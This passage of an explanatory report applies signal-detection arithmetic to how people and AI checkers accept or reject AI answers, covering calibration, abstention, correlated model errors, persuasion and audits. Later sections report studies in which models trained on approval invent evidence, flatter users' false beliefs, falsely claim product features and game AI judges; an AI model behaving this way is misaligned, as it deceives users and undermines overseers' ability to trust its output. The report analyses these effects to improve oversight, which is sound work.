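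Peh and colleagues use a simpler rule in the commercial test they are developing. To pass, a candidate who checks an AI's draft must both catch the errors and leave correct content alone, so doing very well at one can't make up for failing at the other. They apply the same idea to actions, so a candidate who delays or cancels work that breaks no written rule has raised a false alarm. The candidate should instead have asked the person whose decision it was. They also report speed separately from the score, because sending the AI's work on unread is always fastest.

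Their rule prevents anyone from passing by flagging everything, but it doesn't change with the stakes or the base rate, so a candidate who passes could still be too strict for one job and too lenient for another. They have tried the grading only on simulated candidates so far. When they told an AI to play a candidate who checks too much, it mostly behaved sensibly, so the rule has had little testing against excessive suspicion.

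A training exercise in which half of the answers are wrong can also teach people to expect too many errors, which can lead them to reject more correct answers. Short bursts of common targets similarly increased false alarms in Wolfe's experiments. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling people how often the AI is right in their actual work, and by ending the course with a batch of answers that has the same share of errors.

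Once a company has measured ΔH and ΔF, it can calculate the base rate above which its warning does harm and compare that limit with each new model's accuracy. If the limit is 87% and the next model is right 95% of the time, the company should switch the warning off or rerun the experiment. Rerunning it is safer because people may react differently to a better model, but the company can tell from the old figures when a new experiment is due.

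## What helps people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A reviewer with a d′ of 1 makes about 99 mistakes at her best cut-off, barely fewer than the 100 she would make by accepting everything unread. If her d′ rises to 2, she makes about 70 at her best cut-off, which she could not have achieved by changing the cut-off alone. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one (r = 9), the same rise in d′ cuts her lowest possible loss from 555 to 286.

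Moving the cut-off for accepting an answer helps only if it was in the wrong place. Being able to tell right answers from wrong ones more accurately, as Ruth can, can help whatever the stakes and however often the AI is right. The aids researchers have tested can change the cut-off, this ability, or both.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented AI called Theta got half of them wrong. Some of its answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with links to three web pages, some with both and some with neither. People could open the links but not search for themselves, and they never learned whether they had been right. The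 d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Links | 73% | 68% | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | +0.1 | −0.8 |

A negative d′ means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the differences between rows matter more than the d′ values themselves.

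Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They raised acceptance of right answers (H) by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones (F) by 10, with little effect on the cut-off. The difference between the two effects was significant (p = .002). On these figures, links help however often the AI is right, and however serious it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one.

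Explanations mostly made people more lenient, raising acceptance of right answers (H) by 11 points and of wrong answers (F) by about 5. This increases over-reliance, as the researchers rightly say, but it can still improve decisions overall. If both mistakes are equally bad, explanations help whenever the AI is right more than about 30% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one (r = 9), the AI has to be right about 79% of the time. When people already had the links, adding an explanation raised F by more than H, and at r = 9 it would help only if the AI were right more than about 92% of the time.

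People opened a link in about a quarter of the cases where they had any, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When people opened a link, they accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, compared with 75% and 76% when they didn't. They also took about two minutes instead of one. People chose whether to click, so these differences may partly reflect careful people clicking more often. Some participants wrote that they had distrusted answers without links, but Theta's right and wrong answers had links equally often, so having a link was no evidence that an answer was right.

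Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in a way that showed the answer was wrong. One answered "yes" to the Brazil question and then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of a total of about 430 million. None of the twelve explanations for right answers contradicted themselves. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

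Asking the same chatbot again seems to help little. In a preliminary study, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then sent it follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why its answer might be wrong. They kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases.

### Knowing where the AI fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people which kinds of case an AI tended to get wrong in tasks such as spotting fake reviews and classifying satellite images. These descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them notice the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it did well.

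Such a description can improve discrimination without making anyone better at judging a particular answer. In the earlier example of 750 routine and 250 specialist questions, someone who accepts every routine answer and rejects every specialist one accepts 82% of all the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.9, almost as high as Ruth's after her studies.

### Showing people less, or showing it at the right time

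An AI's recommendation can influence people before they look at the evidence, so some designers leave it out. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone. Some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either by itself or with further help. The rest could explore the evidence and its uncertainties but saw no recommendation.

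In this experiment, H and F concern finding a theme that is there, not accepting a right AI answer. All three groups with recommendations needed less evidence before they reported a theme. Their c was 0.2 to 0.3 lower than that of people working alone, while the group without recommendations did not differ significantly from people working alone. The groups did not differ significantly in d′, so the recommendations changed only the cut-off. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge had no effect on their cut-off.

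Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" and recommend designs that keep people's standards of evidence stable. But people working alone were very strict, with a strictness score (c) of about 1.2. The recommendations moved them closer to 0, which would be the best score if themes were present about half the time and both kinds of mistake were equally bad. Exploring the evidence also took people 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 seconds for a plain recommendation.

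Another way to show less is to split a question into parts. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions where the model GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model divided each question into subtasks, and one group of people helped with those where its confidence was low. Another group saw the model's two most likely answers to the whole question, each with a short explanation.

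On 122 test questions, people were right 28% of the time alone and 38% of the time when they saw the two answers, about the same as the model by itself. Seeing the answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right and by 5 where it was wrong. Only the first gain was statistically significant. This fits the researchers' view that people copied good suggestions without getting better at catching bad ones, but it doesn't prove it, because the two gains may not differ significantly from each other.

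When a model split questions into subtasks, accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but fell by 42 on graduate-level science questions. It did not improve when people had to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. The model had based those subtasks on the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, so none of them covered the suspicious behaviour. Each figure comes from a small number of questions.

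Xu and colleagues suggest that subtasks prevent over-reliance because people don't see the AI's answers. But they also describe a screen that shows the AI's proposed answer next to each subtask, so we can't tell from the experiment whether hiding the answers helps.

#### Adjusting to how much people trust the AI

In *Adjust for Trust* (2026), Srinivasan and Thomason changed the help people received based on how much they trusted the AI at that moment. People answered a question, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice and learned who had been right. After each question, they rated their trust from 0 to 10. On a diagnosis task, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong answers when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its right answers when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

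The researchers then showed people an argument for the AI's answer when their trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when their trust was above 8. In a test with a real language model and science questions, distrustful people rejected 44% of right advice instead of 65%, and trusting people accepted 42% of wrong advice instead of 56%. Accuracy when trust was this low or high rose from 58% to 68%. Showing arguments for the AI's answer on every question worked less well and made the doctors less accurate.

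Better cut-offs could explain all of this. Someone who is too strict when she distrusts the AI and too lenient when she trusts it will make fewer mistakes if something moves her cut-off towards the middle in both cases, even if her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) stays the same. High trust may also be justified if the AI is much more accurate than its user.

The method also depends on people reporting their trust, which few would want to do after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from behaviour and the AI's recent record, but the best estimates correlated with people's reports at only about 0.5.

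### When an AI states its confidence

A reader can compare a calibrated percentage directly with p*, so at r = 9 she should accept anything marked 90% or higher.

This rule fails when an AI is overconfident. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers a 95% chance of being right, but only 80% of them are. A reader with an r of 9 accepts them all, including 200 wrong ones, for a loss of 1,800. Rejecting them all would have meant a loss of 800. The overconfidence misleads only readers with an r between 4 and 19, because those with a lower r should accept answers that are 80% likely to be right, and those with a higher r would reject answers even at 95%.

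If an audit shows that answers an AI marks as 95% certain are right 80% of the time, readers can treat "95%" as 80%. This correction doesn't help if the AI is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring GPT-5-mini's confidence on conversations with possibly deceptive AIs, and none separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than chance.

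#### How well calibrated are current models?

Models released in 2026 differ a great deal in how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested several on images of charts, using 34 questions in three versions each. The stated confidence of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 98%, but it was right 84% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol also averaged 98% confidence and was right 97% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was equally accurate, but its stated confidence averaged 89%.

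Underconfidence can do as much harm as overconfidence. If every answer carried its model's average confidence, a reader with an r of 9 who took the percentages literally would accept all of Gemini's answers and reject all of Fable's. On 100 answers from each model, she would lose about 141 units with Gemini, compared with 84 if she rejected them all, and 97 with Fable, compared with 26 if she accepted them all.

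A good result on one task may not carry over to another. Sánchez asked models questions that required combining several financial documents, and GPT-5.6-sol was right only 83% of the time, even when it received just the documents that held the answer. Sánchez reports that models were as confident on this task when they were wrong as when they were right. An automatic grader produced the accuracy figures, and an audit found that some of the study's conclusions depend on that grader.

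*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen slightly older models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Models were graded by *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, and five models did worse than guessing.

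The Brier score depends on both accuracy and calibration, so a score worse than guessing doesn't by itself prove overconfidence. An AI that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, the worst average score a calibrated model can get. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, so its stated confidence was badly wrong.

Models can also misjudge which problems they can solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only about 10% of them. The model made these estimates before starting work, so they don't show how confident it would be in a finished proof that was wrong.

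#### Confidence in words

Chatbots more often express doubt in words, and people respond to it. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people yes-or-no medical questions and showed most of the participants answers from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people agree with the AI less often and get more questions right. Impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

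The researchers added these hedges to both right and wrong answers, so a hedge was no evidence that an answer was wrong. Like a general disclaimer, a hedge could make people stricter about accepting answers or prompt them to check other sources, which the experiment allowed. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers.

A hedge is more useful if the AI hedges wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose an AI that is right 90% of the time hedges on 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. A hedged answer is then about 69% likely to be right, and an unhedged one about 93%. A reader with an r of 9 should accept the unhedged answers and reject or check the hedged ones.

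Tone can make it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found across nine studies with 450 people that an opening such as "I'm happy to help!" made people see a model as more competent and rely on it 30% more. Politeness doesn't show whether an answer is right, so a company could calibrate its model perfectly and still make readers accept its answers too readily by changing the greeting.

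### Letting the AI decline to answer

An AI that knows how sure a reader needs to be can decline to answer when it is less sure than that. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that tests of AI models should state such a target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p should answer when

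p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and with a target of 90% it loses 9. If a test has no penalty for wrong answers, guessing can raise the score but never lower it.

The penalty, t/(1 − t), equals the cost ratio, r, when t is the reader's acceptance threshold, p*. A test with a penalty of 9 therefore rewards the model for answering exactly when a reader with an r of 9 would want to accept its answer.

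The same target won't suit every reader. Suppose a calibrated AI answers 1,000 questions. It is 95% sure of 600 answers and 60% sure of the other 400, but readers don't see these percentages.

| | Loss at r = 9 | Loss at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers everything, reader accepts everything | 1,710 | 190 |
| AI answers everything, reader rejects everything | 810 | 810 |
| AI answers only above 90%, reader accepts what it answers | 510 | 270 |

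The losses in the last row include one unit for each of the 240 right answers the AI withholds. The 90% target helps the reader with an r of 9 but makes things worse for someone playing a quiz with an r of 1, who would do better with a 50% target.

The method also depends on calibration. A model that is 95% confident in answers that are right 80% of the time will still answer when the target is 90%, and will lose an average of one point per answer. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, an earlier benchmark found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining questions they cannot answer.

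A reader could instead tell the AI how bad each mistake would be and let it choose. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models decisions of this kind, where the threshold has the same formula as p*. In one, the penalty was 100 for supporting a struggling student unnecessarily and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout, so the model should intervene if the chance of a dropout is above 9%.

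Before training, the models often chose actions that contradicted their own stated probabilities. They also changed those probabilities when the researchers added the costs, although the evidence about the student was the same. Training made their choices much more consistent, including on subjects and wordings they had not seen. The researchers also trained models to notice when one of the costs was missing, in which case the right response is to give a probability and leave the decision open. The models were small enough to run on local hardware, and earlier studies found larger ones fairly consistent.

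### Using another AI as a first filter

An AI checker can read every answer before a person does, but it also has its own threshold for accepting one. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's requirements or failed exactly one. The models could always see the customer reviews that exposed the error. Some recommendations also included an explanation of how the AI that made them had supposedly reached and verified them.

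A long, confident account made the checkers reject more right recommendations. The table gives the pooled results for the version in which the customer reviews did not show which restaurant they described. The figures are converted because Chen and colleagues treat rejection as the signal.

| Account of the first AI's work | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
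| None | 61% | 1% | 2.4 | +0.9 |
| Short | 50% | 1% | 2.3 | +1.1 |
| Detailed | 40% | 0% | 2.7 | +1.6 |
| Detailed, claiming an extra check | 40% | 0% | 2.7 | +1.6 |

The effect varied widely between models. Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of right recommendations with no account and 96% with the longest account. The rate rose much less for two Claude Opus models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

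In about 60% of the mistaken rejections, the model cited difficulty telling which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated that complaint and reduced mistaken rejections for every model. Three of the five models still rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts grew longer. Their stated reasons suggest that they sometimes treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed it.

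Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, the detailed account is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong one is about 15 times as bad as rejecting a right one. If 90% of the recommendations were right, which is more likely at work, accepting a wrong one would have to be about 135 times as bad. The study doesn't show what happens when errors are hidden, because the evidence against each wrong recommendation was on the screen.

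These checkers would make poor final judges but useful filters. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and a person reviews only the answers rejected by a checker with the rates in the top row. She would review about 450 answers instead of 1,000, and the checker would accept only one or two wrong ones. With detailed accounts attached, she would review about 640, and the extra 190 would include one or two wrong answers.

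People can't always use the checker's confidence to narrow down which rejections to review. Qwen's average confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4%) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9%). Gemma 3 27B was about 16 points less confident when it wrongly rejected one, so a person could use its confidence to decide which rejections to review first.

### When two models agree

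A second AI that approves the same answer adds less reassurance than it seems to, because AI models tend to get the same questions wrong. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were right. They measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means that two equally accurate models err on exactly the same questions. The median was 1.00 for runs of the same model, and open models from different families still averaged about 0.6.

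Suppose two checkers each approve 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and 80% of the answers are right. The first approval has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the odds that an answer is right from 4:1 to 16:1. The table shows what a second approval adds, using Li and Hai's statistical model for the correlation of 0.6.

| Second checker | Likelihood ratio of its approval | Odds that the answer is right | Probability |
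|---|---|---|---|
| Makes independent errors | 4 | 64:1 | 98% |
| Different model, correlation of 0.6 | 1.8 | 28:1 | 97% |
| Same model again, identical errors | 1 | 16:1 | 94% |

The second approval is weak evidence because the second model is unusually likely to approve a wrong answer that the first approved. An independent checker would approve 20% of those answers, but one with a correlation of 0.6 would approve about 50%. Someone with an r of 49 could accept the answer after two independent approvals, but not after two from models this similar.

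Correlated errors weaken a second model's agreement as evidence more than they weaken its objection. In this example, a rejection by the second model takes the odds from 16:1 back to 4:1, whether its errors are independent or have a correlation of 0.6. People therefore learn more from a second model's objection than from its agreement. A test, an original source or a person who hasn't seen the AI's answer can provide better confirmation if their errors differ from the AI's.

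Adding more models doesn't solve the problem if they tend to make the same mistakes. If models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority answer from a large enough group would almost never be wrong. But with a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, the formula from Li and Hai gives an error rate of about 14% however many models are used, compared with 20% for one model. In Li and Hai's data, asking one model three times and taking the majority answer hardly helped.

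A simple majority is often the wrong rule for a committee of models. Li and Hai have the committee accept an answer when at least k of its n models approve, and they choose k to minimise the expected loss. The best k depends on r(1 − π)/π, which also sets a single reviewer's cut-off, so a committee should require more approvals when wrong answers are common or accepting them is especially bad.

On questions held back for testing, the average loss was 60.3 with a simple majority. Choosing the required number of approvals from the costs, the base rate and each model's error rates, while treating errors as independent, lowered the loss to 52.5. Allowing for shared errors lowered it to 50.8. More than four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from adjusting the number of approvals to the costs and error rates, which a company can do before it has measured how often its models fail together.

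## Does the best threshold change if answers are shaped to win acceptance?

So far, the answers have stayed the same whatever cut-off the reader chose. In practice, companies gain when people accept their AI's answers, and developers train AI systems on what people approve of. In an earlier example, a page reference tripled the odds that an answer was right. If readers start accepting answers because of their page references, the company has a reason to put one on every answer. If it does, a page reference is no longer evidence that an answer is right, and the reader's d′ falls even though she judges as carefully as before. The base rate of right answers can also fall if the company puts its effort into making answers convincing instead of right.

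### A company that knows which answers are right

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how far someone can sway a rational person just by choosing what information she gets. In its example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendants are guilty. He can choose how to investigate, but he must report what he finds. The investigation that wins him the most convictions points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then look guilty, and the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows why he chose that investigation.

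A company can do the same with AI answers. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers are right, and a reader with an r of 4 accepts anything that is at least 80% likely to be right. Without more information, she would reject them all. The company knows which answers are right and wants her to accept as many as possible, so it puts the label "80% confident" on all 400 right answers and on 100 of the 600 wrong ones. The label is calibrated, so she accepts all 500 answers that carry it, and one in five of those is wrong.

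No other labelling rule would win more acceptances. If she accepts a share A of the answers, at least p* of those must be right, and only a share π of all the answers are right. So

A × p* ≤ π

and the most the company can achieve is A = π/p*, which here is 0.4/0.8, or 50%. If π is already at least p*, the company doesn't need labels, because she will accept everything.

The reader gains nothing from these labels. She loses 400 units by accepting the 100 wrong answers, and she would also have lost 400 by rejecting everything, one for each right answer. If the company had labelled only the right answers, she would have lost nothing. The labels are equally useless to her at any r that puts her threshold above π, because the company keeps adding wrong answers until she is indifferent between accepting and rejecting.

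Now suppose she insists on 90%. The company can label only 44 wrong answers, so she accepts 444 answers (44%), and one in ten of them is wrong. If she chose 90% because her r is 9, she again gains nothing over rejecting everything. But if her r is still 4 and she has decided to be stricter, her loss falls from 400 to 178.

| Threshold she applies | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Loss at r = 4 |
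|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 80% | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 90% | 444 | 44 | 178 |
| 99% | 404 | 4 | 16 |

So the best threshold changes if the company responds to it. When the answers are fixed, a reader with an r of 4 who insists on 90% rejects answers she should have accepted. When the company responds to her threshold, she gets better labels instead. Her F falls from 17% to 7% while her H stays at 100%, so anyone who measured both rates would mistake the better labels for better judgment.

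The stricter rule is hard to stick to. Once she has an answer that is 85% likely to be right, she does better to accept it, and a company that expects her to accept such answers has no reason to improve its labels. The company is more likely to believe that an organisation will follow a written rule than that one person will keep a resolution.

### How well the model fits a chatbot

The company in this example knows which answers are right. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that their result doesn't require the sender to know the truth, because "the truth" can stand for the best evidence the sender could obtain. But weak evidence limits how much a reader can gain by being stricter. If the company's best evidence never shows an answer to be more than 85% likely to be right, a reader who insists on 90% will accept nothing and lose 400 again.

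Language models often lack good evidence about their own answers. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince another AI, acting as a juror, that the defendant was guilty. Its reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved. Against a sceptical juror, the models went from about one invented claim per trial to more than six during training. When questioned, they sometimes judged these claims to be true, and they became worse at recognising inventions as training went on. Some of the inventions were therefore mistakes rather than deliberate deception.

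The second assumption is that the sender commits to a rule. American prosecutors must by law disclose evidence that favours the accused, which is one reason Kamenica and Gentzkow think the assumption is reasonable in court. A released chatbot treats similar questions in similar ways for everyone, which is a weak form of commitment, but the company can change the chatbot or its hidden instructions at any time. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses partial commitment, using the example of a central bank whose report a political leader sometimes dictates. In the labelling example, suppose the company sometimes ignores its rule and labels everything. If it does so more than one time in six, more than 100 of the 600 wrong answers get a label. Fewer than 80% of the labelled answers are then right, and a reader who knows this will accept none of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender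 never gains more without commitment than with it.

That result depends on the reader knowing the rule. Kamenica (2019) says the theory concerns people who understand how the information they receive was produced, and few chatbot users do. A reader who knows the rule never does worse than she would by rejecting every answer. But if the company labels all 1,000 answers and a reader who doesn't know the rule still believes the labels, she accepts 600 wrong answers and loses 2,400 units, six times what she would lose by rejecting everything.

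Answers shaped to win acceptance can mislead even a careful reader. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers someone who updates her beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires, but doesn't know that a chatbot picked its examples to fit what she already thought. Each example makes her surer, although she learns nothing about the world from any of them.

Finally, the reader in the model can't check an answer herself. Suppose she could do so perfectly, at a loss of 0.2 units per check. With a C_A of 4 and a C_R of 1, she should accept an answer unchecked only if it is at least 95% likely to be right. The company can then get her to accept about 21 wrong answers instead of 100, and her loss falls from 400 to 84. This assumes that she uses the check, but a persuasive argument may discourage her from doing so. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026),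 when AI judges saw only an argument for an answer, they erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers. Without an argument to read, they tried to work out the answer themselves, and sometimes rejected a right one.

### What training on approval does

Answers can become more persuasive without anyone planning it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people cannot see that an answer is wrong, this training does not penalize the error.

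Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive what this does when a user states a false belief. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of each possible answer grows in proportion to e^(βs), where s is the answer's score and β is how hard the training pushes. It follows that

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

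where an answer's weight is e^(βs). Suppose an AI agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4, and agreeing answers have three times the average weight. The odds become 3 to 4, so the AI now agrees 43% of the time. If correcting answers have the larger weight, the same training makes the AI agree less.

Shapira and colleagues then scored agreeing and correcting answers with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As they picked the top-scoring answer from larger sets, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. Training on approval can therefore improve most answers while making a large minority worse.

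The effect on a reader can be large. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested AI shopping assistants that knew whether a product had the feature a customer wanted. Training one of them on user satisfaction changed how often it told customers that the product had the feature:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
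| Likelihood ratio of the claim | 7.4 | 1.4 |

If 40% of products have the feature, the assistant's claim was 83% likely to be true before training and 49% likely afterwards. A customer who needs to be 80% sure should have believed the assistant only before training. Tests of the models' internal probabilities suggested that they still contained most of the information about which products had the feature, but their answers no longer reliably reported it.

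The best-known experiment on this question provides less secure evidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had a few minutes to judge each answer from an AI before and after it was trained to win acceptance. The answers became hardly any more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70% in two versions of a reading task, and from 30% to 48% in programming. Some of the faulty programs passed every test that people wrote for them, so the training had made people's tests, as well as their impressions, less reliable for catching errors.

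In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the original study's code. In the reading task, the AI saw stories cut so short that it could not have answered most of the questions, and the reward model did not see the stories at all. They reran one version with the full text and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the AI no longer gained approval at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they agree that training on approval gives an AI some incentive to mislead. Their result suggests that the damage from this training depends heavily on how much the judge can see.

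*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) supports this with small models trained to win an AI judge's approval on school mathematics problems. With one judge, acceptance of a model's answers rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a larger judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed the same. In this report's terms, answers that merely look right gain less acceptance when the judge has a higher d′.

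#### Do people reward the wrong answers?

People's preference for agreeable answers is weaker than these results might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human judgements about AI answers. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. When users made mistaken moral claims, the gap was 23 points in favour of agreement in one collection and 2 points against it in another. A company can therefore reduce the problem by choosing whose approval it collects and on which questions.

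People can still rate a chatbot lower when it is more accurate. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed one version of a chatbot to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept disputing its answers, this version was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. In two studies of about 200 people each, participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, and trusted it less. However, they were rating policy discussions and feedback on emails, not the answers the researchers had tested for accuracy. They also rated deliberately flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one.

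An answer can mislead without being designed to persuade. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer made 14 AI judges reject it about 13 percentage points less often on average. Explanations written to be persuasive had no larger effect than plain ones.

All this makes a stricter threshold less useful than it was in the labelling example. Wei and colleagues trained some models against a neutral AI juror, who started out 50% sure of guilt, and others against a sceptical one, who started at 10%. The sceptic needs evidence with a likelihood ratio nine times as high to reach the same final belief. The models trained on the neutral juror used false information in 73% of trials, and those trained on the sceptic used it in nearly all of them. Real readers may be harder to fool than an AI juror, but if a reader can't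 tell real evidence from invented evidence, asking for more evidence can just lead the model to make more up.

### Random audits

A stricter threshold increases the reward for looking convincing, and it may also reject right answers that look weak. Auditing a small random sample avoids both problems because it checks whether answers are right, however convincing they look. The audit also estimates accuracy and can remove the incentive for careless work.

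Suppose a supplier gains g by passing off a careless answer as a careful one, and loses L if an audit catches it. If the customer audits a share a of the answers, carelessness brings in (1 − a)g − aL on average. That is zero or less when

a ≥ g / (g + L)

If skipping a proper check saves the supplier $2 per answer, and getting caught means losing $98, the customer needs to audit 2% of the answers. The supplier must not be able to predict which ones. If the customer audits only the answers that look doubtful, the supplier can avoid audits by making careless answers look good.

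The 2% audit rate assumes that an audit always exposes carelessness. If only one in five careless answers is wrong, and an audit can catch only the wrong ones, the required rate rises to 10%. If the auditor also misses half of the wrong answers, it rises to 20%. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check their own models may be fooled just as the people in the experiment were, so an auditor needs more time or better evidence than an ordinary reader.

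The incentive works only on someone who can lose L, such as a freelancer who submits AI-written answers or a company whose contract promises refunds for errors. A chatbot that has finished training does not become more careful when a user catches its errors. The user can still learn from her audits how far to trust it, but the company loses almost nothing if she cancels her subscription. With L close to zero, the formula gives an audit rate close to 100%, so she can't deter carelessness by checking only a sample. Published tests and court rulings like the one against Air Canada can raise L far above what any single customer could impose.

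Developers can apply the same arithmetic during training, where g is the extra reward for a convincing but careless answer and L is the penalty when a trusted check finds it wrong. There is some evidence that rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's approval helps. When Wang did this, the larger of the two models gained about five percentage points in accuracy, but the smaller one showed no clear gain. Wei and colleagues best balanced persuasion and honesty by combining penalties for misleading tactics with instructions on acceptable ones. Training the models to recognise invented claims did not reliably make them more honest, because a model that can spot such claims still benefits from making them unless training penalises doing so.
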